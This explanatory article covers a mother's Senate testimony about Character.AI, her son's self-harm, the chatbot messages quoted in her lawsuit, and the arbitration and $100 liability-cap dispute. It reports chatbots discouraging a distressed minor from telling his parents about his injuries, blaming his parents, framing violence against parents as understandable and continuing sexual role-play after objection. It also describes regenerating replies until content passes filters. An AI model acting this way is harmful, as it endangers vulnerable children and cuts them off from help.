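# Jane Doe's Senate testimony on Character.AI: her son's injuries, forced arbitration and the $100 liability cap

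## Who is Jane Doe, and what did she tell the Senate?

Jane Doe is the pseudonym of a mother from East Texas who testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025. She said under oath that chatbots on the Character.AI app had encouraged her autistic teenage son to harm himself and had turned him against his family. She also said that the company behind the app had forced her lawsuit into private arbitration, relying on a contract that capped its liability at $100. She appears in court papers as A.F., and her son as J.F. Her son survived and was living in a residential treatment centre at the time of the hearing.

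### The company

Character.AI lets users talk with AI-generated characters, many of which imitate celebrities or fictional figures. Users can choose a character someone else has published or create one and give it a personality. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character Technologies, Inc., which runs the app, and opened a test version to the public in September 2022. In 2024 Google licensed the technology and rehired both men, in a deal worth $2.7 billion according to The Washington Post's *US senators weigh regulating AI chatbots to protect kids* (2025). Doe is also suing Google, alleging that it helped Character.AI get started while knowing the dangers. Google spokesman José Castañeda told the newspaper that Google had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's technology.

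The company has since entered Chapter 11, a US bankruptcy procedure, so that it could sell itself under a court's supervision. It announced this on 12 October 2026 in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". On 2 December, it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the app's buyer, for more than $32 million, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney is to pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company holds. Both sales still needed the bankruptcy court's approval, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December. The accounts of users under 18 do not pass to the buyer.

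### The hearing

Doe testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired it, and Richard Durbin of Illinois was the ranking member, or senior Democrat. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), lists five witnesses, all of whom took an oath. Doe spoke first, followed by two other parents. Megan Garcia of Florida lost her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, to suicide after he used Character.AI. Matthew Raine of California lost his 16-year-old son, Adam, to suicide after months of conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. The other witnesses were Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, and the psychologist Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association.

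Some accounts confuse Doe's story with those of the two bereaved parents. The Washington Post attributed to her a line about a company treating "my son's life as collateral damage", but the official record shows that Garcia said it. Two days after the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley's office, in *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), referred to "several parents who lost their children to suicide" and did not mention Doe, who had not. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, correctly described the three parents as having children who "died by suicide or engaged in self-harm".

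Nobody from the industry testified. Senator Josh Hawley said he had invited representatives from "the companies" and had asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, directly. Zuckerberg declined, according to Hawley's office in *ICYMI* (2025). Hawley named only Meta when he discussed the invitations, so it is unclear from his remarks whether Character.AI was invited.

Doe testified under oath, which gives her account some weight. But with those chairs empty, nobody in the room had any interest in testing it, and the senators who questioned her were openly on her side. Character.AI responded by email the next day. Its spokesperson, Kathryn Kelly, told NPR (2025) that the company sent "our deepest sympathies" to the parents, and the company said it was working to make its chatbots safer.

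### Her account

Doe said that before J.F. used the app, he was a happy, social teenager who was close to his siblings and hugged her every night while she cooked dinner. In 2023 he downloaded Character.AI, which Apple's app store then listed as suitable from the age of 12. The complaint that opened her lawsuit says this happened around April, when he was 15, and that his parents did not know. He was learning at home at the time. According to the complaint, his parents had taken him out of school some years earlier because it was not following his special education plan, and he had thrived at home.

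She told the senators that within months she no longer recognised him. He became paranoid and had panic attacks every day. He stopped eating and bathing, lost 20 pounds, and screamed and swore at his family, though he had never sworn at them before. He had homicidal thoughts and began to injure himself, once in front of her and his siblings. When Durbin asked each parent for the earliest warning sign, Doe said her son had isolated himself in his room. She said that depression and anxiety followed, and that he did not want his parents to have his phone at night.

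Doe eventually looked for an explanation on J.F.'s phone. When she took it from him, he attacked her and bit her hand, and the family had to restrain him. This happened in late October 2023, according to the complaint. About a week later, the complaint says, she took the phone while he slept and found a message urging a younger sibling to download Character.AI, with a screenshot of one of his chats. That led her to the app. She said reading the conversations felt like a punch in the throat. By her account, chatbots had encouraged J.F. to hurt himself and blamed his parents for it, mocked the family's Christian faith, drawn him into sexual exchanges, and presented killing his parents as an understandable response to limits on his screen time. She stressed that all this had happened in a home with parental controls and no social media.

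Doe can speak first-hand about the change in her son and the messages she read, but not about what caused the change or what anyone at the company intended. She partly acknowledged that she was inferring intent when she said that the chatbot, "or really in my mind, the people programming it", had encouraged him.

Doe had trouble getting help. She recalled that when she told a psychologist about the app, she was told that a chatbot "isn't real". When she asked whether it would matter more if a person had done the same things, the answer was always an immediate yes. J.F. later needed psychiatric care in hospital. By the hearing, he had spent about six months in residential treatment, under constant monitoring to keep him alive. Doe said the family had first placed him there because he was suicidal. She also said her other children were traumatised.

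Doe sued on 9 December 2024 in the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas. She credited Garcia, who had sued Character.AI that autumn, with giving her the courage. A second Texas mother, A.R., joined the suit on behalf of her 11-year-old daughter, B.R. The defendants are Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The case centres on product liability law, which holds manufacturers responsible for injuries caused by defective products. The plaintiffs argue that Character.AI was dangerous by design and that its makers failed to warn families. Doe called hers the second such suit against an AI company in the United States.

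Doe's account of what followed takes up one paragraph of her testimony and provoked the senators most. She said Character.AI "forced us to arbitration", a private procedure in which an arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a judge and jury. She said the company relied on its terms of service, the standard contract a user accepts when opening an account, which J.F. had "supposedly signed when he was 15" and which capped the company's liability at $100. Then, she said, it refused to take part in the arbitration it had demanded. More recently, by her account, it had made J.F. answer lawyers' questions under oath in a deposition while he was in a mental health institution, against the advice of the team treating him. She told the subcommittee that the company had "silenced us the way abusers silence victims".

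### Three versions of the testimony

Doe's testimony exists in three texts. The fullest is A.F. (2025), *Testimony of A.F.*, the three-page written statement she submitted for the hearing, with two court filings attached. One filing is the 126-page complaint, which includes screenshots of the chats. She cites the other for the arbitration and the $100 liability cap. She writes that she went along with arbitration because the company had made it clear that a refusal would leave the family "stuck in appeals for years". The family began the arbitration, she says, to have the contract declared void.

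Her spoken testimony was a shorter version of this, cut to fit five minutes, and it is less exact in places. In the official record of her speech, the chatbot "convinced us not to seek help", but in the written statement it convinced "him", which matches the complaint. The written text is the safer guide on such details. The six months in treatment, the psychologist's reaction and the order in which the warning signs appeared all come from her answers to senators after the speech, as does her statement to Hawley that J.F. had never harmed himself before he used the app.

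The third text is a set of written answers to Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat on the subcommittee who was not among the senators present. The copy that the Senate Judiciary Committee published has no date, but it must come from around October 2025, because it says an arbitrator ruled in the family's favour within "the last few weeks", ten months after the complaint. That estimate is consistent with another witness's answers, *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media* (Torney, 2025), which are dated 21 October.

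These answers report that Character.AI delayed paying the arbitrator's fees and that, after insisting on J.F.'s deposition, it asked him no more than ten minutes' worth of questions. The September texts mention neither. But the document is a different kind of evidence from the other two. It is written in Doe's voice ("I am not an expert. I am a parent"), yet it cites law reviews in footnotes, briefly explains contract doctrine, and is signed by her lawyers, Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project and Matthew Bergman of the Social Media Victims Law Center. It is useful as a record of what the family went through, but its general statements about arbitration law are the argument of one side's counsel.

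### What she asked of Congress

In her written statement, Doe asks for transparency, safety testing and certification by a neutral third party before AI products reach the public. When Senator Katie Britt of Alabama asked each witness for the one change they most wanted, Doe chose testing before release. She said that children had become the experiment, and that her family would have been more cautious if they had known that the app's 12+ rating was not really a 12+ rating.

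She also asked for a children's online safety law that covers both social media and generative AI, which is software that produces new text or images. Her family had kept J.F. off social media, and a law limited to social media would not have covered the app he used.

Her other requests concerned what happens after a child has been harmed. She wanted Congress to make companies clearly liable for injuries from AI products, as they are for unsafe consumer goods. The law on this was unclear. Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut told the hearing that companies defend themselves in these lawsuits by calling AI a service, which would put it outside product liability law. She also asked Congress to preserve a family's right to bring its case in open court, "subject to public scrutiny", instead of in closed arbitration. Hawley and Durbin both said that they wanted to let victims sue.

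The answers to Booker go further on nearly every point. They call for an outright ban on forced arbitration clauses in chatbots' terms of service, and for a recall of any product already on the market that its maker cannot show to be safe. They also propose age checks, parental consent for minors, and a duty to alert parents with linked accounts when their child is in crisis.

"I'm not against AI or AI technology and innovation," Doe told Hawley. She compared the safeguards she wanted to seat belts, which car makers added while continuing to improve their cars. Unlike Garcia and Torney, she did not ask at the hearing for everyone under 18 to be kept off companion chatbots. In her lawsuit, she goes further and asks the court to take Character.AI offline until the defendants can show that they have fixed its defects.

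## What did the chatbots say to her son, and did they cause his crisis?

The public knows about J.F.'s chats mainly from the screenshots in Doe's complaint, *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2024). Hawley displayed some of the same messages on posters at the hearing. The screenshots show several characters saying alarming things to a distressed boy of 15 or 16, but they are weaker evidence about what made him ill.

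### The messages

A character called Shonie told J.F. that it used to hurt itself when it was sad, and that this had brought a moment's relief. It presented this as a secret it was sharing "because I love you a lot". According to the complaint, J.F. had not raised the subject. Doe told the hearing that the message came from the "Billie Eilish bot", a character imitating the singer, but the complaint names Shonie. Futurism's *Google-Backed AI Startup Tested Dangerous Chatbots on Children, Lawsuit Alleges* quotes more of the message, including the words "I'm glad I stopped". The complaint's summary omits those words, as did Hawley when he read from the message. They make the message sound less like an invitation to self-harm, though it could still have given a teenager the idea.

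After J.F. began injuring himself, another character blamed his parents for it, writing, "They are ruining your life." Hawley said the chatbot was playing a woman named Ellen. Other characters found fault with ordinary family life. When Doe forgot to buy something J.F. wanted for drawing, a character called Astolfo said it was as if his parents were trying to "kill" his hobbies. Another character, which claimed to be a psychologist, said his parents had almost stolen his childhood.

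J.F. told one character, which the complaint does not name, that he planned to show his parents his injuries so that they could help him. "Bro, that ain't the move," it answered, adding that his parents did not sound like people who would care. J.F. replied, "You're right." This may be the most damaging exchange in the complaint, because a child who intended to get help appears to change his mind.

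Some characters reacted differently. One asked J.F. to promise not to hurt himself again and told him to call a hotline. Another, "Bully Xiao", criticised him for thinking that self-harm would get him attention, but also insulted his mother. The complaint acknowledges both replies and calls the app's responses "uneven".

The chatbots used the Bible to attack the family's faith. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the hearing, Hawley reads out a message claiming that the Bible requires a rape victim to marry her rapist, and that Christians "literally pretend those verses don't exist". He does not say which character wrote it. J.F. used to attend church on Sundays and youth activities on Wednesdays. According to the complaint, he now refuses to go and says he does not believe in God.

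The complaint's example of sexual role-play is a character titled "Your mom and sister", which made an advance and continued after J.F. objected. The family says it cannot see all of his chats of this kind.

The best-known message came after J.F. complained to a character about his screen time. According to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit*, a report by NPR's Bobby Allyn, the character said it was sometimes not surprised to see news like "child kills parents after a decade of physical and emotional abuse". It then said it had "no hope" for his parents. Neither the report nor the legal complaint names the character.

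The complaint describes this message as encouragement to murder. Doe's description, that the chatbots called killing his parents an "understandable response", fits the text better. The message likens a limit on phone use to years of abuse, which is bad, but it does not tell J.F. to do anything. The Billie Eilish character came closer to that when it called him a "spoiled kid" for not standing up to his parents and told him to "just do something about it", without saying what.

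The lawyers' claims about self-harm also go beyond the quoted messages. Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing Doe, says in its summary, *A.F., on behalf of J.F. v. Character Technologies*, that chatbots "instructed and encouraged" J.F. to hurt himself. No message quoted in the complaint's text gives him instructions. That allegation rests on what J.F. told his mother when she found photographs of his injuries on his phone and asked about them.

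### How he got past the parental controls

Doe and her husband had set Apple's parental controls to block any app rated above 12+. J.F. could install Character.AI without asking them because it was rated 12+ until July 2024, when the rating changed to 17+.

The parents also limited J.F. to two hours of free screen time a day, but that was still more time than the average Character.AI user spent on the app. The average was 93 minutes a day in September 2024, according to Sensor Tower data in The Washington Post's *An AI companion suggested he kill his parents* (2024). The family's other precautions focused on social media, and J.F. had agreed to stay off TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram. When Doe first searched his phone, she looked through his texts, emails and notes.

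Doe later criticised Apple as well as Character.AI. In her written answers to Booker, which the Senate Judiciary Committee published, she says Apple does not check the quality of its ratings, warn parents they may be meaningless, or correct those it knows to be misleading. She points out that Apple gives a 12+ rating even to apps whose makers say children under 13 should not use them.

Apple is not a defendant, however. According to the complaint, Character.AI misrepresented the app to Apple to reach children, and even a 17+ rating protects nobody because the company does not verify users' ages. The claim about ratings is too sweeping in J.F.'s case, because his parents' settings would have blocked a 17+ app on his phone, although he might still have found the website.

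### When did it start?

Doe's side and the company disagree about when J.F. began using Character.AI. The company's dates come from its March 2025 motion to send the case to arbitration, which Doe attached to her Senate testimony.

- April 2023: J.F., aged 15, downloads the app, according to the complaint. His behaviour starts to change shortly afterwards.
- About May 2023: He first injures himself, if Doe was right when she told the hearing that the family discovered the chats six months later.
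- 23 May 2023: Character.AI launches its mobile app, according to the company.
- 1 July 2023: J.F. opens his account, according to the company, giving a false name and disguising his email address.
- Summer 2023: He stops enjoying home schooling.
- September 2023: Doe takes his phone to look for an explanation. He pushes her, and she finds nothing.
- Late October 2023: She takes it again, and he bites her.
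- About 4 November 2023: She takes the phone while he sleeps and finds the chats.
- Shortly before 9 December 2024: J.F. tries to harm himself in front of his younger siblings, and Doe takes him to an emergency room. Her lawyers are preparing the lawsuit at the time.

J.F. could not have downloaded the app in April because it came out in May, but he could have used the website, which was already open to the public. The company itself suggests that he may have used the service before creating the account, or had another, undisclosed account.

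If J.F. started on the website in April, the 12+ rating in Apple's store did not affect how he first reached the chatbots, but if he started on 1 July, his first injuries may have come before his first chat. Doe was recalling events from two years earlier, so her "6 months" may be a rough figure. Character.AI's records could help show when he started, but the company has published only the date of the account.

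### Did the chatbots cause his crisis?

Doe's case for causation depends heavily on timing. She told the senators that J.F. had never harmed himself before, and that his injuries began at the "exact same time" as the message on Hawley's poster. She also told The Washington Post that the dates of other chats matched changes in his behaviour. For instance, his relationship with his younger brother worsened after a chatbot said that his parents loved his siblings more. The complaint says that J.F. had never been violent before, and that his family knew of nothing else in his life that had changed.

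This is a serious argument, but Doe matched the dates herself, after finding the messages and concluding they were to blame. The complaint does not date the individual messages it quotes.

The screenshots are also "just a fraction" of what the parents found, according to the complaint, which says that the defendants hold the rest of the data. J.F.'s iPad may contain more, but he changed its passcode and refuses to unlock it, so his parents keep it in a safe. Michigan Public reported that users could rewrite a chatbot's reply, which the app would then label as edited. The family's lawyers say that nobody edited the chats in the complaint. Even if that is true, only the full logs would show what J.F. had written before Shonie's message, or how many other characters told him to get help.

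Many of the messages quoted in the complaint respond to distress J.F. was already expressing. He complained to the characters about his parents, including how they were handling his symptoms, and told them it was a miracle he had a will to live. The characters' replies to such statements cannot have started his troubles, but they could have deepened them. Of the quoted messages, only Shonie's is directly relevant to how the self-harm began.

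His crisis may have had other causes. J.F. is autistic, and he had struggled at school before his parents took him out. Doe described him to the Senate as a happy, social teenager, but The Washington Post reported that social and emotional difficulties made it hard for him to make friends. Doe told the paper about the chatbot characters, "He almost did want them to be his friends in real life." Loneliness could have made him more vulnerable to the chatbots' messages. It could also have caused both his use of the app and his decline.

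The events after November 2023 are just as hard to interpret. His parents took away every device they knew he could use to reach Character.AI, yet a year later he was in an emergency room. According to the complaint, his problems continued because he was deeply attached to the chatbots, and he made clear he would go back to them at the first chance. But an illness with other causes could have followed the same course.

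Mitch Prinstein, the psychologist who testified alongside Doe, explained how chatbots like these could harm a teenager. He told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that adolescents are unusually sensitive to social approval, while the part of the brain that helps them stop and think is still developing. A chatbot that agrees with almost everything gives them a steady supply of approval. Teenagers learn empathy, compromise and resilience from small conflicts with real friends, and time spent with a chatbot takes away some of that practice.

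Prinstein also suggested that the advice to hide injuries might come from internet forums that encourage young people to harm themselves and conceal it from their parents. As he understands it, chatbots learn from text across the internet, so they can repeat advice from those forums.

This makes Doe's account plausible, but Prinstein was describing adolescents in general and had not examined J.F. He told the senators that psychologists "desperately" need more research on the long-term effects of AI. In *Questions for the Record for Dr. Mitch Prinstein*, Prinstein (2025) says he considers the most powerful studies to be those that link records of what people do on a platform, with their consent, to surveys or health records. Individual cases cannot establish these effects, partly because chatbot use is so common. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told the hearing that three in four teenagers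 had used AI companions. At that rate, many teenagers who become ill will have used one by coincidence.

The chatbots probably made J.F.'s crisis worse and helped keep him from telling his parents about it. It is unknown whether he would have become ill without them, and no trial has tested the question. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Character.AI and Google had reached a "settlement in principle" with families in several states, including Texas, and that the filings contained no admission of liability.

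### The second child, B.R.

The complaint alleges much less about B.R. It says she was nine when an older child at a youth group showed her Character.AI. She downloaded it, "presumably" registering as older than she was, and used it for almost two years before her mother, A.R., found out in October 2024. The complaint says the app repeatedly exposed her to "hypersexualized interactions", and that she developed sexualised behaviour too early as a result.

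In the motion that A.F. attached to her testimony, the company objects that the complaint "does not identify a single message" that B.R. received. That is correct, since the paragraphs about B.R. quote none. The company also dates B.R.'s account to 19 August 2024, about two months before her mother's discovery, but concedes that she too may have used the service earlier or had another account.

The kind of content she describes existed on the app. For a November 2024 Futurism article, which is an exhibit to the complaint, reporters posed as a 15-year-old and received sexual advances from a public character. But this does not show what B.R. saw. B.R.'s age, unlike J.F.'s, supports the suit's claim that Character.AI violated the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that requires a parent's consent before a company collects personal data from a child under 13.

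### The case against the design

Doe's lawyers argue that the messages came from how Character.AI built its product. Their main claims rely on strict liability, which can make a manufacturer responsible for a dangerous defect even without proof of carelessness. They also allege negligence, a failure to warn families, deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

The complaint says that the company trained its model on text that included toxic and sexually explicit conversations, which the model learned to imitate. It says the company then tuned the model to please users and keep them talking, which made it sycophantic. The model flattered J.F. and agreed with him, so it repeated his complaints about his parents in a stronger form. According to the complaint, he was more likely to trust what the characters said because they seemed human and professed love for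 him. It adds that the app had no standard way to interrupt a chat about self-harm and direct a child to help.

The lawyers say a safer design was feasible at little or no extra cost. As evidence, they cite Character.AI's introduction of basic safeguards on 22 October 2024, the date they give for Garcia's lawsuit. They also argue that the company, not the users who create characters, controls what those characters say. This matters because Section 230, a federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what other people post.

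Character.AI would not discuss the lawsuit when it was filed. A spokesperson told NPR that the company had a model for teenagers that "reduces the likelihood of encountering sensitive or suggestive content". The Washington Post described that model as still in development. Michigan Public also reported a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention hotline, and a notice under each chat to treat everything the character says as fiction. In its March 2025 motion, which was about arbitration, the company said it "cares deeply" about its users' well-being and called the claims legally meritless, but did not answer the allegations in detail.

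The pop-up came nearly a year after Doe found the chats, so it is weak evidence of how safe the app was for J.F. in 2023. In answers to Booker published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, Doe also disputes that the company's filters work. She says that when a filter blocks a reply, a child can keep pressing return until the chatbot produces something that gets through. A transcript attached to the complaint shows this kind of failure, with the sexual role-play continuing even as a notice about the company's guidelines appears again and again.

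The suit accuses Google of aiding and abetting. It alleges that Google refused to release an earlier chatbot by De Freitas because of safety concerns, then gave the founders substantial help in launching their own similar product. Castañeda denied that Google had any role in the app's design and told Fox Business' *AI chatbot encouraged teen to kill his parents, lawsuit claims* that the company had not used Character.AI's technology in its own products.

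## How could the company demand arbitration, and where does the $100 come from?

Character.AI based its demand on the terms of service that J.F. accepted when he opened his account. On 10 March 2025, three months after the families sued, it asked the federal court in Texas to send both children's claims to arbitration and to stay, or suspend, the lawsuit. The $100 cap comes from a different clause of the same contract and does not appear in the motion, which is Exhibit B to A.F.'s testimony.

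Google and the two founders filed their own request the same day, relying on the same arbitration clause, according to MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025). Character.AI supported them, arguing that the court should also pause the claims against the other defendants because they depended entirely on the claims against Character.AI.

### The box J.F. ticked

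The company first argued that J.F. had made a contract. On 1 July 2023, when it says he opened his account, users had to tick a box confirming that they understood and agreed to the terms before they could sign up. A blue link to the terms appeared above the box on both the website and the app. Lawyers call this a clickwrap agreement, and US courts routinely enforce them. By August 2024, when B.R. opened her account, the sign-up screen no longer had a box, but a notice beside the "Join" or "Continue" button stated that users accepted the terms by going ahead.

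Courts ask whether the notice was easy to see and whether the user clearly agreed, not whether the user read the terms. The version J.F. accepted had a note near the top warning that users gave up their rights to a judge or jury and to join a class action, in which many people sue together. The full clause, several pages later, sent disputes to individual arbitration under the streamlined rules of JAMS, a private arbitration company, but let users go to small claims court or complain to a government agency.

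It is uncertain when J.F. started using the service. Because the clause covered all disputes that "have arisen or may arise", the company argued that ticking the box in July brought any earlier chats under it, even if he had been chatting since April 2023.

### Why the clause reached his mother

Doe had not accepted the terms herself, but the company said this made no difference because she was suing on J.F.'s behalf. A parent or guardian normally has to sue for a minor, but the claims still belong to the child. The company cited a Texas case in which a dead person's representative had to arbitrate because the dead person had agreed to.

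A parent who sues over their own losses is in a stronger position. Damien Uhl did this in a California case against the gaming company Roblox. More than 160 purchases of Robux, the platform's currency, had been made through his daughter's account, and Roblox argued that he had accepted its terms by buying Robux or by letting her buy it. In its *Order Denying Defendant Roblox Corporation's Renewed Motion to Compel Plaintiff Damien Uhl* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of California refused to order arbitration because Roblox had not proved that Uhl made the purchases himself or that his daughter was acting as his agent. Doe could not use that argument, because she was bringing her son's claims and he had ticked the box himself.

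### Who decides whether a child can cancel?

J.F. was 15, and in Texas and California a minor's contract is voidable, which means it is valid until the minor cancels it. Lawyers call this cancellation disaffirmation. Under Texas law, a minor can disaffirm a contract before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards, as the law firm Haynes Boone (2025) explains.

In her written answers to Booker, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, Doe blurs this distinction by saying that nobody in her state can legally enforce a contract against a minor. That is roughly true once the minor has cancelled the contract, but the distinction affects whether a judge or an arbitrator decides the question. If J.F.'s contract had been void, there would have been no agreement to arbitrate, and judges decide whether an agreement exists. Because it was only voidable, the company could argue that he had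 made an agreement and that his age was a defence against enforcing it.

The company then argued that no judge could consider that defence. Under the terms, "[a]ll issues are for the arbitrator to decide", including whether the arbitration agreement was enforceable. This kind of provision, called a delegation clause, lets the arbitrator instead of a judge decide whether a dispute belongs in arbitration.

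The US Supreme Court made such clauses hard to challenge in *Rent-A-Center v. Jackson* (2010). Antonio Jackson had sued his employer for discrimination and argued that the arbitration agreement he had signed was unconscionable, meaning so unfair that courts should not enforce it. The Court treated the delegation clause as a separate agreement inside the larger one. Jackson had challenged the larger agreement but not the delegation clause specifically, so the clause stood and an arbitrator had to decide whether the larger agreement was unconscionable.

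In *K.F.C. v. Snap* (2022), a federal appeals court in Chicago applied this reasoning to a girl who had opened a Snapchat account at 11 and later sued the app's maker over its handling of biometric data. The judges held that being too young is a defence to a contract, not proof that no contract exists, so an arbitrator had to consider that defence. Character.AI also cited rulings from Florida and Arkansas in which judges sent families' claims about video game addiction to arbitration.

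The result is circular, because even when a child argues that he is too young to be bound by a contract, that contract determines who decides whether he is right. To have a judge decide, he has to challenge the delegation clause itself. Character.AI quoted a ruling that this challenge must rest on different grounds from his challenge to the rest of the agreement. That is hard for a child, because he objects to every clause on the same ground, his age.

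In her complaint, Doe tried to cancel "any and all" agreements J.F. had made with Character.AI. The company argued that this wording was too broad to count as an attack on the delegation clause. A federal judge in California later took the same view in another case, described in *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* (Maatman, Anderson and Bjork, 2025). The minor in that case had cancelled "all contracts" with the games company Moon Active, and the judge left an arbitrator to decide what effect this had.

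Character.AI had the stronger argument on this point, but it was not certain to win. It said that every federal appeals court to consider the question had agreed with it, but that meant only two courts, whose rulings do not bind judges in Texas. The Fifth Circuit, whose rulings do bind federal judges there, had decided only a similar question, when it sent a claim of mental incapacity to an arbitrator in 2002. The Texas Supreme Court disagreed with that approach in *In re Morgan Stanley & Co.* (2009) and held that judges should decide such claims, although its view does not control how federal courts apply federal arbitration law.

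In September 2025, another judge in the same federal district as Doe's case ruled for a family that had sued over an injury. Their son had accepted an arbitration clause when he downloaded the app for a camera drone. According to Haynes Boone, the judge found that the boy had validly disaffirmed, or cancelled, the agreement and refused to order arbitration. A minor's right to cancel can therefore defeat an arbitration clause when a judge considers it. Character.AI's delegation clause was meant to keep a judge from considering that right.

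### The families' answer and the company's fallback

In the complaint, the families argued that J.F. and B.R. were too young to make a binding agreement and that their parents had disaffirmed any agreement on their behalf. They also called the terms unconscionable and contrary to public policy. In a court filing on 25 March 2025, they said the company had "buried" the arbitration clause (MLex, *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue*, 2025).

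The note was near the top of the terms, so "buried" is not quite fair. But the note was behind a link, and a 15-year-old signing up for a chatbot had little reason to open it. Doe's lawyers later argued more broadly, in the answers to Booker, that 99% of American adults do not know they have accepted arbitration in a technology company's terms, citing a study by Roseanna Sommers. That is a good reason for Congress to change the law, but the argument was less useful in court, where conspicuous notice can be enough even if nobody reads it.

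Character.AI also argued, in case the judge did consider disaffirmation, that a minor cannot keep the benefits of a contract while cancelling the obligations. In a 2015 case against Facebook, a federal appeals court found that children who continued using the site after suing had shown they did not intend to cancel its terms.

The company had some evidence of this for B.R. Someone had accessed her account on 31 December 2024, three weeks after the lawsuit began. For J.F., it relied on the complaint's statement that he would return to the app at the first chance. It also said he might have other accounts it had not found.

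This was weak evidence against J.F., because wanting to return to a service is different from using it. The company also used the family's claim of harm against them, by treating his attachment to the chatbots as a sign that he still wanted the contract. It argued in a footnote that even an addicted child could not disaffirm a contract while keeping its benefits.

At least one court has since accepted a similar argument from Roblox. According to the National Law Review, the court held that a girl had not effectively cancelled Roblox's terms because she kept using the platform after suing. It also relied on her parents having created and supervised the accounts, whereas J.F.'s parents did not know he had an account.

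### Why the family agreed to arbitrate

The families at first opposed arbitration, as their lawyers told the company on a video call on 5 March 2025. By 25 March, they still said the clause was unenforceable against children, but they agreed to let an arbitrator decide the question. They told the court that they had "no practical choice" and accused the defendants of a "heads I win, tails you lose" strategy.

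In her Senate testimony, Doe attributes this to a fear of being stuck in appeals for years. A party in a federal lawsuit normally can't appeal until the case ends. But under the Federal Arbitration Act, the law that makes courts enforce arbitration agreements, a company can appeal at once if a judge refuses its request to order arbitration. In *Coinbase v. Bielski* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the trial court must then halt the case until the appeal is over.

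Families do not get the same right. If a judge orders arbitration and stays the lawsuit, they generally have to finish the arbitration before they can appeal. Doe faced a delay even if she won, as Character.AI pointed out in the last paragraph of its argument. Citing *Coinbase*, it said the court would have to stay the case during any appeal.

The motion therefore supports the main part of Doe's account. It gives no estimate of how long an appeal would take, so "years" may be her own prediction or something the company's lawyers told hers. In her answers to Booker, she writes more cautiously of "an even longer delay". She adds that the federal district where she sued is known for moving quickly through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. She would have lost that advantage under a stay.

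On 23 April 2025, Judge Roy Payne granted requests from Character.AI, its founders and Google to arbitrate the claims. His brief written order gave no reasons beyond "reasons orally assigned", according to MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025). The order did not decide whether J.F. could cancel the contract, because the families had already agreed to leave that question to an arbitrator, who later ruled in his favour. The order is therefore poor evidence that the company was right about the law on minors.

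### The $100 clause

Character.AI's terms limit its total liability to a user to "the greater of" $100 or the amount the user has paid the company. *$100 Liability Cap*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes this wording from a copy saved in March 2026. Doe's lawyer has described the cap the same way.

The cap is $100 for someone who uses the app for free. For someone who has paid $10 a month for a year, it would be $120, because the clause counts everything the user has paid in connection with the service, no matter how long ago. If it counted only the last six months, that subscriber's total would be $60 and the cap would be $100.

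The terms J.F. accepted in July 2023 may have been worded differently. Terms.Law's *Score Breakdown by Category* (2026) finds the same cap in a version dated 27 August 2025, three weeks before the hearing but two years after J.F. accepted the terms. Character.AI gave the court the 2023 terms as an exhibit to its motion, but Doe's Senate filing includes only the motion itself. The company told the court that the main arbitration provisions had stayed the same in substance since the app's launch, but it did not say this about the cap. The public evidence for a cap in J.F.'s version is therefore Doe's sworn statement and the wording of later versions.

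ConductAtlas calls such caps standard in technology companies' consumer contracts, but notes that consumer protection law may prevent companies from enforcing them in some places. A cap like this makes more sense when a subscription fails than when a child is injured, but Character.AI's covers "all damages, losses or causes of action".

### A cap is not an offer

A liability cap limits what a person can recover after winning a case. The cap did not entitle Doe to $100 or mean that anyone had offered her that amount to settle.

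Doe described the $100 as a cap on the company's liability in both her written statement and her opening speech. Hawley was the first to call it an offer. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the hearing, he asked whether she had said that the company "tried to force you into arbitration and then offered you 100 bucks", and she answered, "That's correct."

Hawley's question combined two claims, and the one about arbitration was true. Doe may have been confirming the general point without noticing that he had changed a cap into an offer. When he repeated that the company "offers you 100 bucks", she replied "Yes", but went on to talk about why J.F. had entered the treatment centre. Durbin then called it outrageous that the company would "suggest 100 dollars" for what the family had suffered.

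Character.AI told Ars Technica that it had never offered Doe $100 and had never asserted that its liability in her case was limited to that amount. Ars Technica reported on the dispute on 17 September 2025, the day after the hearing.

The available documents fit the company's denial. Doe cites Exhibit B for the $100, but in the motion the company requests only arbitration and a stay, and does not discuss what her claims are worth. She later criticised the arbitration at length in her answers to Booker without mentioning $100. The company could have said something different in the private arbitration, but Doe's side has not published any such offer.

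Doe's original statement was still fair. Character.AI did argue that the contract bound J.F., and if the contract contained a cap, the company could have tried to use it later. Its denial covers what it had said in her case up to then, but the company did not promise never to rely on the cap.

### Could the cap have held?

Character.AI told the court that California law governs its terms. Section 1668 of the California Civil Code prevents people from using a contract to escape responsibility for fraud, for wilfully injuring someone, or for breaking the law. The company could have argued that this section doesn't apply to a cap, because a cap reduces responsibility without removing it.

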